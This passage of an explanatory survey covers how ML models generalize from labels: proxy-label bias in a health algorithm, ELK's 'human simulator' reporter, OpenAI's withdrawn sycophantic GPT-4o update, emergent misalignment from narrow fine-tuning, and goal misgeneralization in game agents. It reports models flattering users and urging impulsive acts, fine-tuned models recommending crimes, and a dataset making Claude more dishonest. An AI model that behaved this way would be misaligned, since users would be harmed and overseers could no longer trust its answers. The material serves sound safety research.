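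The researchers then tested the effect of the label by training new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. Among the highest-scoring 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. So a designer who compared the two models by how accurately they predicted cost would have chosen the one that served the programme's purpose less well.

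Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health.

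### More information about the wrong quantity

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is a proxy, adding an input can improve a model's predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the true outcome. Designers run this risk when they give a model every available input, as they often do, on the assumption that useless ones will do no harm.

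Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's district and for one in ten in the second's, so the records suggest about 4 and 20 past offences. Past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, so suppose the expected numbers of offences next year are 3 and 5. The expected numbers of arrests are then 1.5 and 0.5. A model that takes the district as an input correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, who is likely to commit fewer crimes.

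In general, let X be the inputs the model already has, Y the true outcome and d the change in the prediction when the model also receives the new input. Among people with the same X, the changes d average to zero. The mean squared error on the true outcome then changes by

E[d²] − 2 · E[Cov(d, Y | X)]

where Cov(d, Y | X) is the covariance of d and Y among people with the same X. It is positive if the prediction tends to rise where the true outcome is higher. The first term is never negative, so if the covariance is zero or negative, any new input that changes the predictions makes them worse. In the example it is negative, because the district raises the prediction for the person with fewer expected offences.

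Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested this on a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted future costs. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

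When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, it can be proved that more information generally helps. Designers therefore need to know how the proxy's errors arise before they can decide which inputs to remove, but they rarely have the true outcome to check against.

### Human judgements as labels

For many tasks, the label is a person's judgement of whether an answer is correct or good. A model trained on these labels can learn to predict what is true or what a rater would say. Both rules fit the labels wherever the raters are right.

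Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this choice in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its *predictor* takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. The video could look good because the plan protects the diamond, or because the plan lets someone put a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict that picture, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

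The designers therefore train a *reporter*, an additional part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

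| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | No | No | Yes |

All the training scenes are like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. People cannot reliably label scenes like those in the bottom row, because the hidden theft would fool them too.

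If the raters make mistakes during training, the loss favours the human simulator. Suppose they misjudge 20 of 1,000 scenes. A reporter that always assigns a probability of 0.99 to the rater's answer has a logarithmic loss of 0.010, while one that always assigns 0.99 to the true answer has a loss of 0.102. A better optimizer would then be more likely to find the simulator.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

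Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which the method still produces a bad reporter. Some proposals change the data, and others add a penalty to the loss.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Let the person who staged the tampering supply the labels | The reporter simulates an ideal observer who considers every trick a person could think of, but no others |
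| Use AI assistants to improve the raters' understanding | Gradient descent may discover facts far more cheaply than any process that people can follow |
| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalize complicated reporters | Translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size |
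| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training questions |
| Penalize reporters that read the late stages of the predictor's computation | What a person will believe may be settled before what actually happens |
| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across scenes | The reporter may learn to tell consistent false stories |

The penalty on complexity deliberately uses simplicity bias, and it helps only if the direct translator is the simpler of the two functions. That seems likely for a small predictor, since the translator needs only a kind of dictionary while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor works with individual atoms, even answering how many people are in a room may require a very long translation.

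The penalty on reading late stages fails in a less obvious way. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore save computation by reporting what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe.

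The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A counterexample to this proposal is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary with the state without translating it.

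These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The analysis assumes that the predictor and the raters both make inferences with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network would be messier. They also find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce a direct translator, since the predictor already models the scene. They ask for a method that works in the worst case because a failure might become visible only once systems are too capable for people to check.

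"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) describes penalties on computation and inconsistency as the most promising approaches, because its arguments against them were the weakest. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbot companies train models on judgements from users as well as paid raters. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, making it markedly more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

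OpenAI updates such models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The combined reward thus serves as the label. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

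A change in weights can have this effect, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | **0.66** |

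With the second set of weights, more effective training produces more flattery.

The tests before release did not prevent this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both measured whether users approved of the model.

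OpenAI still regards user feedback as useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but approval sometimes favours the more agreeable answer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may rate an encouraging answer highly and regret acting on it a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

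This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings from users, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from them.

### When the function itself is the wrong one

Some failures of this kind don't require surprising generalization. The programmer Zack Davis gives an example in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a satirical essay about whether training gives models goals. He imagines a system that learns to predict how each action will affect a bank balance, and searches for actions with high predictions. If the search turns up theft and fraud, and these increase the balance, the predictions will steer the system toward more of both.

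Davis thinks the problem is that the designers are "approximating the wrong function". The system would steal even if its predictions generalized exactly as the designers expected. Someone who could recognize theft could easily leave examples of it out of the data, but this system receives only the balance.

The health algorithm fits this description well. Its cost predictions remained accurate for new patients of both races, and the harm came from using them to measure need. The GPT-4o update probably fits too, if OpenAI is right that the combined reward gave agreeable answers higher scores.

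The diagnosis does not fit failures in which the labels are correct. In the bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, every label agreed with the rule for correct nesting, yet many networks learned to count brackets instead. Davis also cites a saying among engineers that anyone surprised by a network has not looked closely enough at the training data. An engineer who looked closely at the bracket data would have seen that it fit both rules, but could not have told from it which rule a given network would learn.

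The remedy depends on whether the problem is in the labels or in the choice of examples. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the same patients and changed the label, whereas the bracket networks needed new strings labeled by the same rule. The reporter in the vault could need either remedy. If raters missed some thefts, better labels would remove the human simulator's advantage. If they missed none, the labels are already right, and the designers need scenes in which they know about a theft that a rater could not detect. But the designers can stage such scenes only with tricks that people understand, so a reporter that simulates a very well-informed person would still answer correctly.

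## Why does fine-tuning on narrow examples change a language model broadly?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. It starts from parameters that already encode features for many concepts, such as medicine, sarcasm or fictional villains. Gradient descent can lower the loss on the new examples by strengthening one of these features. If that feature also affects answers on other subjects, the model will change more broadly than the examples require.

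### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

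Training GPT-4o on nearly identical flawed code, but presenting it as material for a security course, produced little of the broad misalignment. So the effect depended on what the request implied about the answer, and not just on the code.

The teaching control may not work the same way in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This doesn't refute the original result, because the effect was weak in this model and the answers were judged by a different language model than in the original study.

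The effect also occurs without code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. For example, when a model trained on the incorrect car maintenance answers was asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

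Percentages of misaligned answers are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

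### Surprising effects of harmless examples

Harmless examples can also change a model broadly. In later work on *weird generalization*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and one answer gave the number of US states as 38. A modern assistant that used old bird names would have fitted the examples equally well.

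In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a case from commercial training, in which Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. They also tested whether machine learning researchers could predict such effects by reading the training data. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the data induced, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. The datasets came from an automated search for surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict.

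### A narrow solution that training does not choose

Fine-tuning a model to give bad medical advice also changes its answers on other topics, although the model could learn to change only its medical advice. To find out why, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with training that forces models to learn only the narrow behaviour. Every model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned.

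Most of their models used *low-rank adapters* (LoRA). This method keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + AB

The norm of the added part then measures how much fine-tuning has changed the model. In an early version of the experiment, after ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

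Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. The researchers had to cut that share to about a twelfth to prevent the broad misalignment, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · change on other subjects

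The researchers measured the change by the *KL divergence* between the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. With a strong penalty on this change (a large λ), the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so the network could represent the narrow behaviour. With a weaker penalty, some models that seemed narrow became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up their adapters.

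They compared the narrow and general solutions in several ways:

- *Efficiency*: they scaled each solution to a range of norms and recorded its loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower minimum loss, usually at a smaller norm.
- *Stability*: they replaced the trained parameters x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
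- *Drift*: they removed the penalty from a model that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.
- *Effect on ordinary text*: for the same norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pre-training data more.

An invented example with two parameters shows how the first three results can occur together. Suppose the model already has a strong general feature, with weight w₁, and a weaker one specific to medicine, with weight w₂. Fine-tuning raises the harmfulness of an answer by 3w₁ + w₂ on medical questions and by 3w₁ on all others. The training data contains only medical questions, and the target is to raise harmfulness on them by 1. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent finds the least-norm solution, as in the earlier two-feature model.

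| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| Squared norm | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change on medical questions | 1 | 1 |
| Change on other questions | 0.9 | 0 |
| Change on medical questions, with noise at ε = 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.695 or 1.295 |

With the squared error, training would stay at the narrow solution, because its loss is already zero. But language models use the logarithmic loss, which can always fall a little further. From (0, 1), each step on the medical examples would move the weights in the direction (3, 1) and make the other answers more harmful too.

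The example does not explain why the general solution reached a lower loss even when each solution had its best norm. One possible explanation is that a narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question, and the logarithmic loss penalizes such failures heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the next token of the training answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.223. A narrow model that gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the other 5% has a higher average probability, 0.856, but also a higher loss, 0.330. This explanation is speculative, and a language model should rarely fail to recognize a medical question.

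Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a new dataset will generalize. They also did no pre-training experiments, so they can't say why pre-training makes general misalignment such an efficient change.

### Better fit, more misalignment

If the general solution fits the examples better, broad misalignment should increase as the fit improves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in most of their combinations of model and dataset. They trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4 on data that included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

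They also looked for another solution that fitted equally well but did less harm elsewhere. They trained one of the Qwen models on the financial advice many times, varying the *learning-rate schedule*, which sets how the step size changes during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better harmlessness score (on a scale from 0 to 100) than the other.

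| Test questions | Largest advantage in such a pair | Correlation of training loss with harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 questions from earlier research | 17.04 points | 0.83 |
| 320 questions about harm | 2.14 points | 0.75 |
| 200 everyday questions | 4.05 points | 0.51 |

The schedules had probably not found a better solution, despite their 17-point advantage. Smaller subsets of the other question sets gave similarly large differences, which shrank as the researchers added questions. The search also covered only one model and one dataset. Unlike the penalty that Soligo and colleagues used, a new schedule adds no information about how to answer other questions.

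### A character learned in pre-training

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain these results by the characters that a language model learns to imitate during pre-training. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum post, a model has to represent what sort of person is writing. Later training selects and refines one such character, the assistant. On this account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character would give that answer:

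P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) · P(examples | character)

Suppose a helpful assistant hides a flaw in one of every 100 programs it writes, and a malicious assistant does so in half of them. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. Even if the odds start at one in a million, four examples raise them to about 6 to 1. If the user asks for a flawed program to use in a course, both assistants comply, so the odds stay the same. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why models trained on requested flaws do not become broadly misaligned, an effect that developers can exploit through *inoculation prompting*. The same reasoning applies to the bird names, because a writer who uses them is more likely to be from the 19th century.

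The flawed programs are also consistent with an assistant that is harmful only when it writes code. The account therefore has to assume that, before fine-tuning, this character is much less probable than a generally malicious one. That seems reasonable for characters learned from human writing, but the examples cannot establish this assumption about the model's inductive bias.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, the most influential responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them safer. Several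 other influential features responded to sarcasm.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, preceded by instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the recorded directions to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the removal did not separate narrow from general misalignment. The original model had already undergone instruction training, so the directions may not date from pre-training.

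Evidence about where the characters come from is mixed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced influential features to web documents about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did, so the form of the examples matters as well as their content.

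In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they added documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of its pre-training text. On questions that offered a choice between a safe and a harmful action, this model chose the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the extra documents. Both models then received the same instruction and safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the second, so the pre-training text continued to influence their choices after later training.

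### Shared directions in the activations

A related explanation is that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets pushes a model's activations in the same direction, which need not represent a character. If so, a direction extracted from one misaligned model should have a similar effect on others fine-tuned from the same original model.

Soligo and colleagues found support for this in models trained on different harmful datasets. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 across models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Removing one model's direction from models trained on other data also made those models safer.

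Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the result depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. The choice of direction also changed the effect of removing it from the medical model:

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
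|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the misalignment direction found using insecure code made the medical model worse, so this model had no single direction for misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

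They also tested how far the misalignment spreads by measuring, for 822 prompts, how much the original model's activations differed from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts with larger differences, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. They chose the best layer for each model and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt are probably less accurate.

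Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind in models that they had simply instructed to act as villains. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil character. Their result is good evidence against a uniform switch, but a feature for a villain could still become active more easily on prompts like the training examples. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour. Because the account leaves these questions open, it can fit many results after the fact.

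### Loss of earlier safety training

Fine-tuning might also overwrite the training that taught a model to avoid harmful answers. If so, fine-tuning on harmless examples should cause some of the same damage, and fine-tuning should do little of this damage to a model that had no safety training.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, which supports the prediction about harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more.

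The other prediction fails in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues used a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It already gave bad answers in a few areas, but fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the same fine-tuning made the standard version. Fine-tuning the standard version on correct advice in the same areas did not make it broadly misaligned, which is also hard to explain by forgetting alone.

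Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with the pre-trained models they came from. If fine-tuning had only undone safety training and restored the pre-trained model's behaviour, the two would have given harmful answers to mostly the same questions. But their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3. Loss of safety training may add to the problem in some models, but it cannot be the whole cause.

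The evidence best fits the view that fine-tuning uses features the model already has, with effects that depend on the training data. Explanations based on characters and on shared directions partly describe the same thing at different levels, since a feature for a type of character is a direction in the activations. Their predictions differ only when two datasets fit the same character but produce different directions, or fit different characters but produce the same direction.

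### The same breadth makes instruction training useful

Developers also rely on broad generalization. They fine-tune a model on a limited set of requests and good answers, and expect it to follow instructions on tasks outside that set. Marks and colleagues describe an early sign that this could work. Without this fine-tuning, a pre-trained model could act as a basic assistant when its prompt included 14 sample conversations. The prompt did not change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to imitate a helpful assistant.

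Fine-tuning can spread good behaviour in the same way. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after training on insecure code had made it misaligned, and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers to the general test questions were misaligned. Even after further training, it was more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code, so the health advice had corrected the broad behaviour more fully than the narrow one. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents about well-behaved AI systems also lowered harmful choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

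## Does training on an objective make a model pursue that objective?

Developers who fine-tune a model on good answers hope that it will learn the purpose behind them. *Reinforcement learning* lets them express that purpose more directly, as a reward to maximize. But experiments with game-playing agents show that a successfully trained model may not act to maximize the reward in every situation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the belief that it will the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* and describes it as common in machine learning but often overlooked. Researchers disagree about what to expect instead, especially from more capable systems.

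### Learning from rewards

In supervised training, the designers provide both the inputs and the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an *agent*, produces its own data. It observes a state s and chooses an action a using its *policy* π(a | s), the probability that it gives to each action in that state. A reward R follows, but nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. The simplest update rule, REINFORCE, is

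w := w + η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where b is the reward the agent could expect on average. If R − b were always 1, this would be an ordinary gradient step on the logarithmic loss, with the agent's own action as the label. The reward scales the step and can reverse it. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), therefore describe the method as a generalized form of imitation, in which the agent copies its better-than-expected actions and moves away from the others.

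Suppose an agent initially goes left or right with equal probability, and a coin on the right gives a reward of 1. Let b be 0, and let the policy have one parameter, a score that the logistic function turns into the probability of going right. If the agent goes right, a step with η = 1 raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.62. If it goes left, the reward is zero and the probability doesn't change. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.001 of going right needs 1,000 attempts on average to find the coin. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies the same dependence on the starting point, using language models that differ in how likely they are to produce a target sentence before reinforcement learning.

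The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the agent's input s doesn't have to include it. The update strengthens whatever in the network made the action more likely. That could be a response to the coin, to the wall behind it or to open space on the right.

An agent's own progress can also move it out of its training distribution. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

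### Competence in the service of another goal

Shah and colleagues call such cases *goal misgeneralization*. In their definition, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a prompt or brief further training, is enough to make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the feedback in training was correct, but in a new setting:

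- the model is capable of what the intended goal requires
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

One of their examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it can follow a partner that knows the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards. An agent that did nothing would usually have done better. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was incompetence because its behaviour served no goal.

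Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. An agent that exploits a flawed reward function scores highly on it, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a misgeneralizing agent scores badly on the reward used to train it. The two problems can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

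The definition doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations in which the model's turns contain questions about the values of two unknowns and then the value of an expression. When they followed these with "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model tended to output a needless question such as "What's 6?" before the answer.

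### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. They modified games from Procgen, which generates a new level for each attempt so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In each game, they broke a correlation that had held throughout training.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
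| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected keys that it could not use |

In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, and it still got past them skilfully in the test levels. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

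The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Placing it randomly in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Training agents to pursue the cheese was harder: when the cheese was placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to cheese in that region, while a coin in the middle of a level can be far from the end.

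In the keys game, opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. With three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, so collecting all the keys is a good strategy. With six keys and three chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

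### A goal or only a feature?

One can object that these agents have no goals. The CoinRun agent may just have learned to move right in response to images of the game, much as an image classifier may learn to label images containing grass "cow". On this view, the experiments show ordinary shortcut learning, and the word "goal" suggests an inner purpose that nobody has found.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. The agents' training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted a high reward at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it continued through, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so their outputs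 could not both have come from a shared internal goal.

Belrose and Pope take the objection further and argue that a goal is only a summary of behaviour, which comes from many rules that apply in different contexts. They discuss an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at passing flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think the question has no precise answer, and that evolution selected frogs only for behaving well in the situations they were likely to meet.

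Shah and colleagues can accept most of this, since their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a desire to pursue it. The agent that follows the wrong partner incurs penalties whether or not it has either. But someone who moves the frog to a place full of black dots that aren't flies still needs to know what it will do there, and talk of goals is useful if it helps to predict that.

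Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training on an objective makes a model pursue it. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, 96 of them on two different objects in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. If an agent's choices follow a consistent preference, a single score for each object should be enough to predict them. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in the training required consistent preferences.

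The agents also often kept a preference for features of their first target after training on a second. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the new one. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose by colour. So even in simple mazes, which feature becomes the goal depends on details of the set-up.

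### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even training a system hard on an exact loss function does not make it represent that function and keep pursuing it in new conditions. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, but people don't explicitly pursue that goal, and many use contraception.

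Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect the same from gradient descent. A loss function scores only outputs, not what produces them, and the earliest solutions that score well are unlikely to be ones that aim at the score. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so training corrects it wherever it matters, but a goal that fits the training cases and not others never raises the loss. He concludes that once a system's abilities start to generalize, they will generalize further than its intended goals.

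Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller case in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they compare trained models to squirrels. Squirrels evolved an instinct to hoard nuts long before they could have evolved a brain sophisticated enough to store them out of an understanding of winter and a desire for descendants. Similarly, a taste for sugar evolved more easily in people than a concept of nutrition, and the taste persisted when sweets became cheap and unhealthy. They argue that gradient descent also strengthens the most easily reached mechanism that improves the score. They add that the training data for chatbots, like that for the reporter in the vault, does not distinguish being helpful from seeming helpful to people.

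Evolution is a single precedent, and it changed genomes by selection rather than by following a gradient. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection and replies that evolution is the only known case in which an optimization process has produced general intelligence. That makes evolution relevant, but one case cannot show how often a different process would produce the same result.

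The CoinRun result supports the more modest part of the argument, since training on a correct reward produced an agent that competently did something else. It does not support the further claim that a more capable system's goals would be impossible to correct, because changing 2% of the training levels largely corrected this agent.

### A fitted line contains no squared error

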